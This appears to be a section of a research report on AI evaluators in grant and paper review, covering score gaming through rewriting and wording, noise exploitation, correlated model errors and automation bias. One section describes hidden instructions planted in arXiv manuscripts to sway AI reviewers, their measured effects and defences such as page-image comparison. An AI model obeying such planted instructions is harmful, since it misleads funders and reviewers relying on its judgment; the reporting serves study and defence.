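*Review Arcade* did not test the edited papers on other models or on human readers, so it shows only that a model's own feedback can raise that model's scores. This would help an applicant who correctly guessed which evaluator the funder uses.

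### Larger gains and other readers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gain from a single rewrite. They gave an OpenAI model a paper's text and an AI review of it, and asked for a better version. Across 60 papers submitted to ICLR, the AI conference, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

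The reviewers included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models, so the benefit was not confined to one company's products, although the OpenAI reviewers tended to be more generous. Baumann and colleagues found mostly stylistic changes in the new versions, but some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. That may be one reason why Hatzel and colleagues, who adapted the same editing instructions but checked each edit, found no clear gain.

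*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent editing system with stricter limits on content. The system could reframe a paper and rephrase its explanations, but it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. For up to eight rounds, it used the AI reviewer's comments to choose the next edits and kept a new version only if the reviews improved. Across more than 500 unpublished papers, scores rose by an average of 1.47 points out of ten with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. Three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point.

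One of those papers tested five methods on two datasets. Its score rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, a weak acceptance, after a rewrite that added no methods or datasets. The AI reviewer first complained that two datasets were too few, then listed them as a strength.

Yang and colleagues call AI reviewers "easier to impress than to convince", but the reviewers still responded to some weaknesses. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5. The edits made the criticism harsher in almost a third of the rounds, though the overall score sometimes rose anyway because the reviewer gave more weight to the strengths it now identified.

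They also report that rewrites tuned to one model raised scores from another. *AppliedScientist* (2026) found something similar with a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, raised its average score from 5.50 to 6.15. The paper concludes that the improvements were genuine. They may have been, since the system could run new experiments, but agreement between two AI reviewers is weak evidence of that because both could favor the same kind of writing, as the models that preferred GPT-4's product descriptions did.

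Settling the matter would require human readers to compare the original and rewritten versions without knowing which is which, and Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. The nearest evidence in Wang and colleagues' survey comes from work on AI judges in general, where optimising text for high AI scores did not correspondingly improve how humans judged it. If the same is true of proposals, gaming would help an applicant pass an AI triage but not persuade the human panel.

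Even a modest gain could matter in triage. Baumann and colleagues measured a gain of 0.45 points out of ten, which corresponds to about 0.25 on UKRI's six-point scale. That is nearly one standard deviation of Gemma's scores in the test by Thelwall and colleagues. No experiment has tested whether rewriting helps grant applications as much, but if it did, it would lift an application from the middle of the ranking to about the top fifth.

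### Which wording moves the score

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, varied one feature of the writing at a time. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write several versions of each. One pair of versions differed in how confidently they stated their claims, and another in features linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. They told Claude to keep the scientific content the same, and automated checks showed that it mostly did. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

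The confident version scored higher more often than the cautious one with every reviewer.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident / cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
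| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

Most of the average differences are under half a point on a scale of 1 to 10. They matter most near a cutoff. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21 per cent of papers. It would have done the opposite for 2.8 per cent.

Most of this effect came from lower scores for cautious writing. The original papers contained about 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. The cautious versions therefore differed far more from ordinary academic prose. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions clearly above them. An author who already uses few hedges has little to gain from sounding more confident.

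Hedges can also carry meaning, so a reader who sees "may" in every other paragraph could reasonably suspect that the evidence is weak. An automated test of factual consistency rated the cautious versions somewhat lower than the others, which suggests that the extra hedging changed the claims a little. But a score drop of up to 0.8 points still seems large for papers with the same results.

Applicants who hedge heavily, whether from habit, training or honesty about what could go wrong, are therefore at a disadvantage. This is awkward for funders, who ask applicants to identify risks and cannot expect them to be certain about experiments they have not run.

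Non-native writing made little difference. Average scores for the native-like and non-native versions were within 0.1 points of each other, and no reviewer had a statistically clear preference. That is encouraging for people who write in a second language, but both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, so the test did not cover clumsy English. However, when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style and presentation, it preferred the native-like version almost seven times as often as the non-native one. A funder could introduce that bias by adding a line about presentation to its rubric.

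For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models review 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR papers. They also found that more cautious claims about novelty lowered scores by more (an average of 0.35 points out of ten) than bolder ones raised them (0.19). Emphasising the comparisons a paper already reported added 0.29, and playing them down took away 0.30. Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler changed almost nothing. The choice of writing tool mattered too. When Claude Opus 4.8 made all the supposedly favourable changes at once, scores rose by 0.38, but when GPT-5.5 did so, they barely changed.

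Li and colleagues told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. This stricter reviewing lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently shrink the gaps between differently worded versions.

AI reviewers can also fail to react when the substance does change. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who edited 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims, and others made only surface changes. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. Applicants may therefore not need to rewrite a proposal to hide a flaw, because the evaluator might miss the flaw anyway.

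### Picking the luckiest draft

An applicant can also benefit from an evaluator's random error without writing anything better. Suppose she has ten equally good drafts, scores each once and submits the one with the highest score. If the scores vary randomly around the same true value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n drafts will on average exceed that value by

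gain = σ × E(n)

where E(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten drafts E(n) is 1.54, so if σ is 0.3 points, the winning draft scores 0.46 points too high.

| Drafts scored | E(n) | Gain if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 |

The gain disappears if the funder's evaluator reads the winning draft afresh. The applicant mistook a lucky score for a better draft, and on average that draft will score no higher than the others in a new reading.

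But drafts can also differ in ways that consistently raise or lower an evaluator's scores, even if a perfect judge would rate them equally. Suppose these stable differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the random error is still 0.3. With one reading per draft, the best of ten appears to gain 0.55 points, but only 0.17 would remain on a second reading by the same evaluator. If the applicant averages ten readings of each draft, which reduces the random error, the apparent gain falls to 0.34 but the lasting part rises to 0.28. How much of that 0.28 the applicant gains with the funder depends on how far the funder's evaluator favours the same features.

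An applicant can benefit from luck in the scoring by submitting all ten drafts as separate proposals, because the deciding evaluator then scores each one and only one score has to be high enough. A limit of six applications, like the one NIH introduced, would reduce the expected gain only from 0.46 to 0.38 points. Merging near-identical proposals before scoring would reduce it more.

Real evaluators can be much noisier than the example. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review each of ten papers ten times. A paper's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the same formula, the highest of ten scores for an unchanged paper would be about 0.75 points too high with the first two models and 1.9 with Gemini. A company selling proposal-writing software could present either figure as proof that its product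 works.

Noise can't explain the results of Yang and colleagues, however. They averaged three reviews of each version, and Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.28. Picking the highest-scoring of eight versions would therefore add about 0.23 points through luck, far less than the 1.47 they measured. Noise probably explains more of what Li and colleagues found. When they emphasised a paper's evidence, papers that had first scored between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.05 points, while those that had scored 8 or more lost 0.19. An unusually low first score is often partly bad luck, so it tends to rise on a second reading whatever the author changes. An applicant who revises after a harsh AI review may wrongly credit the revision for a higher score.

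### Hidden instructions

A more direct method is to address the model in text that human readers don't see. In June 2025, several papers on arXiv, a public archive of research manuscripts, turned out to contain hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such papers by July, but the count came from searches for typical phrases and would have missed less obvious instructions. The instructions found ranged from simple requests for praise to detailed frameworks for the assessment. A search of published papers found none, but authors could easily have removed them before publication.

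It's not clear that these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one on an AI reviewer, which ignored the request not to mention weaknesses. The review was positive, but the model had rated the same paper very highly without the instruction, and cheating can make little difference when an evaluator praises almost everything.

More carefully designed instructions have worked in experiments. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about hidden instructions in peer review, describes tests with 26 rejected ICLR papers and four commercial models, where such instructions reliably changed the tone of reviews. Wang and colleagues cite other experiments where hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported. Attackers got stronger effects when they used the evaluator's scores to refine their instructions, and some of these effects transferred to other models.

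In the larger comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite, some models remained highly vulnerable to manipulation while others were considerably more resistant. A newer model is therefore not automatically safe. A good test result also may not hold if the funder changes its prompt or text-extraction software, so a funder would have to test the whole system it plans to use.

Current AI tools still follow hidden instructions, as conferences have shown by planting their own. Organisers can hide a harmless instruction in a paper that makes an AI-written review include a telltale sign. In one set of tests, such a sign appeared in 98.6 per cent of AI reviews on average. The ICML conference used the method in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Baumann and colleagues report that it flagged about 1 per cent of reviews and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. Those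 reviewers were presumably using ordinary chatbots, which an overworked grant reviewer might also use.

The most direct defence is to compare what a person sees on the page with the text that software extracts from the file. PhantomLint does this by reading an image of each page and checking any mismatch for instructions. According to *ChatGPT*, the tool's results depend on how accurately it reads the image, and it can be expensive to run on many documents. Grant applications can also contain figures, and Wang and colleagues report that changing figures alone has altered AI scores.

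Another defence is to ask a model to check a document for instructions before reviewing it. This caught many fixed instructions and moved scores back towards normal, but it worked less well once attackers adapted to it. Training the reviewing model against progressively stronger attacks has worked better, at least against the attacks its developers tried.

None of these filters can stop the rewriting that Yang and colleagues tested, because it contains no hidden instructions. ICML rejects papers with hidden instructions but lets authors use AI to improve their writing, and disclosing that use would not lower the score. Hidden instructions are easier for a funder to deal with, because once it finds them, the applicant can hardly deny the intention. A confident rewrite, by contrast, looks like good writing, and some rewrites are in fact well written.

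### Grant calls and tenders

None of this research documents hidden instructions, or any other deliberate gaming of an AI evaluator, in a real grant application or contract bid. This absence is only weak evidence that such gaming doesn't happen. Anyone can search the manuscripts on arXiv, but only the funder or buyer can search the proposals it receives, and it has little reason to publicise what it finds. Many applicants also don't know whether an AI evaluator will read their work, which makes gaming less attractive. The incentive will grow as more organisations announce that they use one.

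The human check at the "la Caixa" Foundation was built to catch proposals that the triage filter flags by mistake. It covers only flagged proposals, so one that successfully gamed the filter would go straight to the ordinary reviewers.

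## What happens when everyone uses the same tools?

An applicant who uses AI to improve a proposal gains an advantage over applicants who don't. If everyone uses it, that advantage disappears, and reviewers can no longer learn much from the quality of the writing. If funders all adopt similar AI evaluators, a proposal that one of them wrongly rejects could fail with the others too.

### What good writing used to reveal

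Funders can't watch applicants at work, but they can see how much care went into a proposal. Careful writing takes time, but less for people who know the subject and have already planned the project, so it can be a sign of competence and commitment even if the prose has no value in itself. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, arguing that an action reveals ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

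For example, suppose an award is worth 100 days of work, and a carefully written proposal raises the chance of winning it by 20 percentage points. Careful writing is then worth 20 days. A strong applicant can do it in 10 days, so it pays. A weak applicant, who has to read up on the field and invent a plan, needs 30 days, so it doesn't. Reviewers can tell the two apart as long as

strong applicant's writing cost < gain in chance × value of award < weak applicant's writing cost

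If AI halves the writing time, the strong applicant needs 5 days and the weak one 15. Careful writing is now worth the time for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. Any saving of more than a third would have the same effect here, so the signal can disappear long before drafting time falls to zero. Strong applicants still have to write carefully, because otherwise they would look worse than everyone else.

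Careful writing gradually becomes a weaker sign of a strong applicant as more weak applicants use AI. If half of all applicants are strong and a fifth of the weak ones use AI, strong applicants still write 83 per cent of the careful proposals. Once all the weak applicants use it, strong applicants write only 50 per cent, the same as their share of all applicants, and careful writing no longer helps reviewers identify them.

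### Freelance bids before and after ChatGPT

The clearest measurements of this effect come from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to grade proposals for coding work, about 960,000 from before ChatGPT and a large sample from afterwards. Five of the nine criteria measured how closely a proposal fitted the job, and the other four covered general relevance and writing quality. The site's click records showed how long workers had spent on each proposal.

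Before ChatGPT, a proposal grade one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher grades, and the time they spent predicted whether they would complete the job successfully. After March 2024, a standard deviation was worth only about $15, even though grades had become more spread out and it represented a larger difference. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer got lower grades.

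Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the earlier market and removed the signal completely. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures are estimates from the model, not observations of the real market.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million bids around the launch of the website's AI tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how well a bid matched the job description and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for bids written without the tool, perhaps because employers couldn't tell which were which. But Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or pay, so a weaker signal doesn't necessarily lead to much worse decisions. Their data end five months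 after the launch, and worse effects may have come later.

Grant applications are very different from these bids, which took less than two minutes to write on average. A specialist who reads a full research plan can judge the plan itself and needs indirect clues less. Reviewers from neighbouring fields, or staff doing a quick triage, rely on such clues more. Research funders are therefore plausibly losing a useful signal, but the freelance data can't show how much.

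### Was polish ever a fair test?

Some people will not miss good writing as a signal, because it has always been easier for native speakers and for applicants who can pay for help, whatever the quality of their science. Heimo Müller of the Medical University of Graz, who has spent almost four decades applying for grants and evaluating them, notes in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) that some grant-writing companies advertise a success rate of 65 per cent in one European Innovation Council competition, about three times the average. The companies may choose promising clients, so the figure doesn't prove that their writing works that well, but plenty of applicants evidently think it is worth buying.

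AI offers similar help to people who can't afford a consultant. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that scientific English changed markedly in 2024, most strongly among scholars working in non-native English settings. They suggest that language models help these scholars meet the demands of publishing in English. Funders should welcome the loss of polish as a way to tell proposals apart if it mainly reflected applicants' money and native language.

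The freelance data support part of this argument. Before ChatGPT, employers valued proposals that fitted the job, as evidence that the worker had read the description and thought about it. Galdin and Silbert found no reliable sign that employers valued general writing quality. AI can imitate such evidence as easily as it corrects grammar, so a funder can't remove the unfair part of the signal and keep the useful part.

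If writing quality becomes less informative, reviewers may also rely more on reputation, which favours established applicants over newcomers. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between workers' reputation scores and contact from employers rose by 22 per cent after the AI tool appeared. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but that AI use eroded this link. The paper warns that editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions instead. If grant reviewers do the same, a young researcher who writes in a second language could gain from AI help with the text and then lose out for having no reputation.

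### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Funders reward features such as a detailed work plan or a thoughtful list of risks because good projects usually had them. Applicants learn which features score well and supply them whether or not the project is good. Müller argues that consultants were already doing this extensively before AI arrived, and that AI makes it cheaper.

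A specific list of risks used to be decent evidence that an applicant had thought a project through. A language model can now produce five plausible risks, each with a remedy, for almost any project. A funder could respond by asking how likely each risk is and who will deal with it, but a model can answer those questions too. Müller therefore expects more detailed criteria to reward more sophisticated proposal writing, not better research. His essay draws on experience and has no data on how AI-written proposals perform.

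The law does the most damage to criteria for which applicants can produce the evidence without doing the work behind it. Preliminary results from a real experiment, or a partner hospital's agreement to recruit patients, still take effort to obtain, and a funder can check them. An AI evaluator that reads only the proposal can't make that check. Applicants can also rehearse for the evaluator with a similar model, which is harder to do for an interview.

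### AI use in US grant proposals

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of US grant proposals that Times Higher Education covered in August 2026, offers evidence from real funding competitions. It draws on about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large research universities, including unsuccessful ones. About 4,100 had gone to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences. The study also uses the public abstracts of 131,000 NIH and NSF awards that started between 2021 and 2025.

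To estimate AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with two sets of reference texts. One set consisted of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the other of the same abstracts after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. The reasoning resembles working out the proportions of a mixture:

frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

Here α is the share of sentences that AI has modified. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences, 5 per cent of AI sentences and 2 per cent of the sentences under study. Then α is about 25 per cent. The real calculation combines many words.

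As AI use rose from 2023 onwards, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with an α of about 10 to 15 per cent. The method examines only the wording of the abstract, so it would miss a researcher who got an idea from a chatbot and then wrote the proposal without help.

Qian and colleagues also measured how distinctive each abstract was. They used a language model to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for abstracts on similar subjects. They calculated the average distance between each abstract's list and the lists for everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstract by that distance against others from its own year. They compared each researcher's proposals and awards with the same researcher's other proposals and awards, so lasting differences between researchers could not explain the results.

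Abstracts with more AI use were less distinctive at both NSF and NIH, among proposals as well as awards. NSF awards at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those at the 25th. For NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points.

AI's writing style doesn't seem to explain the difference, because rewriting the 2021 abstracts with GPT-3.5 barely changed how distinctive they were. But the study doesn't show that researchers' ideas are converging, although the Northwestern Innovation Institute, which promoted it, concludes that they are. The study was observational, and the rewriting test can't rule out that researchers use AI for their more routine proposals and write the adventurous ones themselves.

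The study found that proposals with more AI use tend to be closer to what the agency has just funded. Its ranking doesn't show whether proposals as a whole have become more alike, because it compares abstracts within each year. If all of them moved closer to past awards by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same.

At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. If the usual success rate were 20 per cent, that would mean a fifth more awards. NIH awards with more AI use also produced about 5 per cent more publications in their first year or two, but no clear increase in papers among the 5 per cent most cited in their field. Qian and colleagues found no reliable difference at NSF on any of these measures.

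One possible reason, Qian and colleagues speculate, is that NIH's reviewers favour safe projects with a clear plan, which AI may help researchers describe. Researchers may also have used AI more on proposals that already had better prospects. Both universities were large research institutions, so the results may not apply to smaller ones that give applicants less help.

The NIH result suggests that the human reviewers may reward AI-assisted proposals, or something that goes with them. An evaluator trained on past decisions, like the filter at the "la Caixa" Foundation, could give an even greater advantage to proposals that resemble earlier winners. Applicants would then use AI to imitate last year's awards, and the evaluator would be trained on this year's. This loop is still hypothetical. The US data contain no AI evaluators, so they can't be used to test whether it occurs or whether AI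 evaluators favour AI-written text.

### Six rounds of writing and review

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated repeated resubmission with AI on both sides, using research papers rather than proposals. One program, the research agent, wrote and revised the papers, and another, the review agent, decided which to accept.

The researchers collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten AI topics and gave the keywords from each one to the research agent. For each set of keywords, the agent searched for earlier work, chose an idea and designed an experiment. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so it predicted the results and wrote a paper around them.

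The review agent played three reviewers, who scored each paper from 1 to 10, read the authors' reply and reconsidered. It then played a senior reviewer, who summarised the reviews and added a score. Papers with an average of at least 6 passed. In a test on 100 real ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, the agent matched the conference's decision 74 per cent of the time.

In the first round, the AI-written papers, whose results were invented, averaged 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. The gap was small, but the two averages were on either side of the pass mark, so 78 per cent of the AI-written papers passed, compared with 49 per cent of the human-written ones.

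A language model then revised the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, up to five times. The first revision raised the average score by 0.30 points for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. Every AI-written paper had passed after two revisions, but 5 per cent of the human-written papers still had not passed after five. Some papers probably passed by luck, since one scoring just under 6 could pass on another reading without being any better.

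The low-scoring human-written papers were more likely to deal with bias, risks, attacks on AI systems or the limits of a method. Real ICLR reviewers had given the papers that never passed about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. Human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts generally scored lower with the review agent, which Li and colleagues call an aversion to critical statements. The pattern was reversed for AI-written papers, perhaps because they described problems in a consistently positive tone.

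The evidence is a correlation, and some of the papers may actually be weak. But it fits the finding that AI reviewers give lower scores to cautious wording. If AI evaluators treat proposals the same way, a researcher who wants to find out why a popular treatment fails would be at a disadvantage against one who promises to improve it, and over several rounds applicants would learn to promise improvements.

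Li and colleagues also asked people to judge the 15 pairs of papers on the same keywords where the AI-written paper had the largest lead. The human judges preferred the human-written paper in 57 per cent of cases and the AI-written one in 33 per cent. Choosing the most extreme pairs probably exaggerates the disagreement, but the result shows that a large lead for the AI-written paper was a poor guide to human opinion.

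People checked the revised AI-written papers against 174 criticisms that rewriting could have addressed, and found improvements on 81 of them (47 per cent). The rising scores therefore partly reflected better papers.

In a separate test, a language model polished human-written papers without changing their content. Once it had polished 40 per cent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The papers also became more like the AI-written ones on most measures of style. Authors who keep revising for a higher AI score may therefore sound alike, whatever their research is about.

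DeepSeek models did both the writing and the reviewing, which could have favoured the AI-written papers. However, the same patterns appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini model reviewed the papers. All of these models are now well out of date, and the simulation can't show how often real authors or applicants would behave this way.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

If a funder rejects a good proposal, the applicant can usually send it to another. This second chance is worth less if both funders' evaluators make the same mistakes.

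Suppose each funder's evaluator wrongly rejects a good proposal 10 per cent of the time, and an applicant sends the same good proposal to five funders. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same evaluator, and it always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, the chance is one in ten, because the first rejection guarantees the other four. In practice, the same model can give different verdicts on different runs, and funders use different rubrics, so one in ten is the upper limit.

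Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

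Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for ten smaller open-weight evaluators (five models, each given two sets of instructions).

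A simple model shows what such correlations could do to the five applications. Suppose the evaluators share one verdict on a proportion ρ of proposals and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is then ρ, and the chance that all five reject a good proposal is

ρ × 0.1 + (1 − ρ) × 0.1⁵

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all five reject | Good proposals rejected everywhere, out of 10,000 |
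|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| 0.56 | 1 in 18 | 560 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between evaluators' errors removes most of the protection that five separate evaluators seem to offer. The exact figures depend on how the errors overlap. At a correlation of 0.56, the chance that all five are wrong falls from one in 18 to about one in 32 if they share errors more loosely, but that is still some 3,000 times the chance with independent evaluators.

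The same problem affects a single funder that asks several models to vote. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel of n evaluators is worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was not meaningfully more accurate than its best member.

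A more varied panel helps only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the eleven models were worth 3.8 independent votes. But the panel's majority verdict was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A funder may therefore prefer the best models even though their mistakes overlap more.

Human reviewers share prejudices too, but they disagree so often that an applicant who is unlucky with one reviewer may well do better with the next. A consistent AI evaluator would remove much of this luck, including the luck that lets a good proposal succeed on its second attempt.

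Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used a varied selection of language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job.

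Shared evaluators can also have benefits. In another of their simulations, each firm had one job and each applicant could accept only one offer. When all firms used the same model, the people who got jobs liked them better on average, because the same favourites received several offers and could choose among them. Applying to more firms also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when they chose at random.

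In research funding, this second benefit could slow the growth in applications, because researchers have less reason to apply to five funders that will all give the same answer. The first benefit may not carry over, because researchers can often hold several grants at once. If the researchers whom the shared evaluator rates highly keep all their awards, those it underrates get nothing.

### Mistakes that writer and evaluator share

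A model that evaluates a proposal may also share weaknesses with the model that wrote it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without showing them the right answers. One of them, a Qwen model, accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had got more right on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

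The pattern extended beyond model families. Goel and colleagues found that all nine evaluators gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

This could happen with proposals even if the evaluator had no preference for AI style. If a drafting model tends to choose an unsuitable statistical test for a clinical trial, an evaluator with the same tendency will probably approve the choice. A second opinion from another company's model would catch some of these errors, but fewer than if the two models made mistakes independently.

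These measurements come from test questions, chatbot answers and CVs. None of them shows that a good proposal has failed with several funders because their evaluators shared a flaw, and few funders are known to use AI for triage yet. But researchers could estimate the risk from existing data. Thelwall and colleagues ran six models on the same UKRI applications, so they could check how often several models gave a low score to the same application when human reviewers had rated it highly.

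## Does a human signature still mean that someone judged the proposal?

Organisations that use AI evaluators usually promise that a person will make the final decision and catch the software's mistakes. Someone normally signs the decision, but the signature only proves that they approved the result. They may have read very little of the proposal.

### How the reading shrinks

Suppose an official has to evaluate twenty bids of 300 pages each. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 200 hours. An AI tool summarises each bid in ten pages, with a list of strengths and weaknesses, and the official reads all twenty summaries in less than seven hours. She sees nothing obviously wrong, changes some wording and adopts the text as her evaluation. Her authority is unchanged, but she has read about 3 per cent as many pages as the bids contain.

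Nobody in this example decided to let a machine do the judging. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes a similar official in *Abdicated Judgment*. Short of staff and close to a deadline, the official reviews an AI tool's fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors and adopts it as the agency's decision. Tillipman thinks that accepting polished text is a logical response to such pressure.

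"No apparent errors" is a weak test, because a summary can be wrong in ways that its reader can't see. The official can check a summary's statements about a bid by looking up the passages. At forty statements per summary and three minutes per check, this would take 40 hours for all twenty bids, still far less than reading them. But if a summary leaves out a bid's best feature, she would have to read the bid to find out, because checking every statement won't reveal the omission.

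More signatures may not help much. Suppose four people approve an evaluation in turn, and each would notice half of its errors by reading the bids. If all four read the bids, only about 6 per cent of the errors would remain. If the last three read only the first person's report, they would probably miss any plausible-looking error that the first person missed, and close to half of the errors could remain. US source selection works partly like this, because a board evaluates the bids and writes a report for the official who makes the award.

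### Do reviewers accept what the machine gives them?

Automation bias is hard to identify from a single mistake, because people also make mistakes without a machine. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none:

automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

Suppose reviewers miss a flaw in 70 per cent of proposals when they work alone, and in 90 per cent after reading an AI summary that praises the plan. The summary has then raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points. The rate without AI can already be high, since human reviewers missed most of the planted errors in the manuscript trials mentioned earlier. An official who misses an AI tool's mistake might therefore have made the same mistake alone.

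The two organisations with figures on how reviewers treat AI output did not make this comparison, and their results differ. In the Portuguese business programme, reviewers' summaries became almost identical to the model's once they had the tool. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, reviewers reinstated about a quarter of the proposals the AI flagged in the trial, and more than a third once the filter was live.

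How each organisation set up the work may explain part of the difference. The Portuguese reviewers received a finished draft and had to write something new only if they disagreed with it. At "la Caixa", reviewers who disagreed only had to put the proposal back. Making disagreement easy may reduce automation bias. However, the programmes differed in almost everything else, and the Spanish reviewers may have disagreed so often because the filter was often wrong.

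Neither organisation planted errors in the AI output to see how many its reviewers would catch. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often an official would sign a false finding.

### What the law asks of the official

Section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US federal buying, limits how far an official may rely on other people's work. It applies to negotiated contracts, in which an agency can weigh quality against price. The official who makes the award, called the source selection authority, may use reports and analyses that others have prepared. But the decision must represent that official's "independent judgment", and the official must document it, including the reasons for any tradeoffs. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*, which covers events into October 2026, still cites this section as the governing rule.

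According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), no federal acquisition rule specifically covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Judges therefore apply the ordinary standard for government decisions. An agency must not act arbitrarily, and it must show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice.

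Tillipman explains how courts have applied this to human evaluation teams. The deciding official can adopt a team's analysis without repeating it or documenting every detail. But an official who merely "parrots back" the strengths and weaknesses of each bid has not done enough, and must also give their own reasons why one bid is the better buy.

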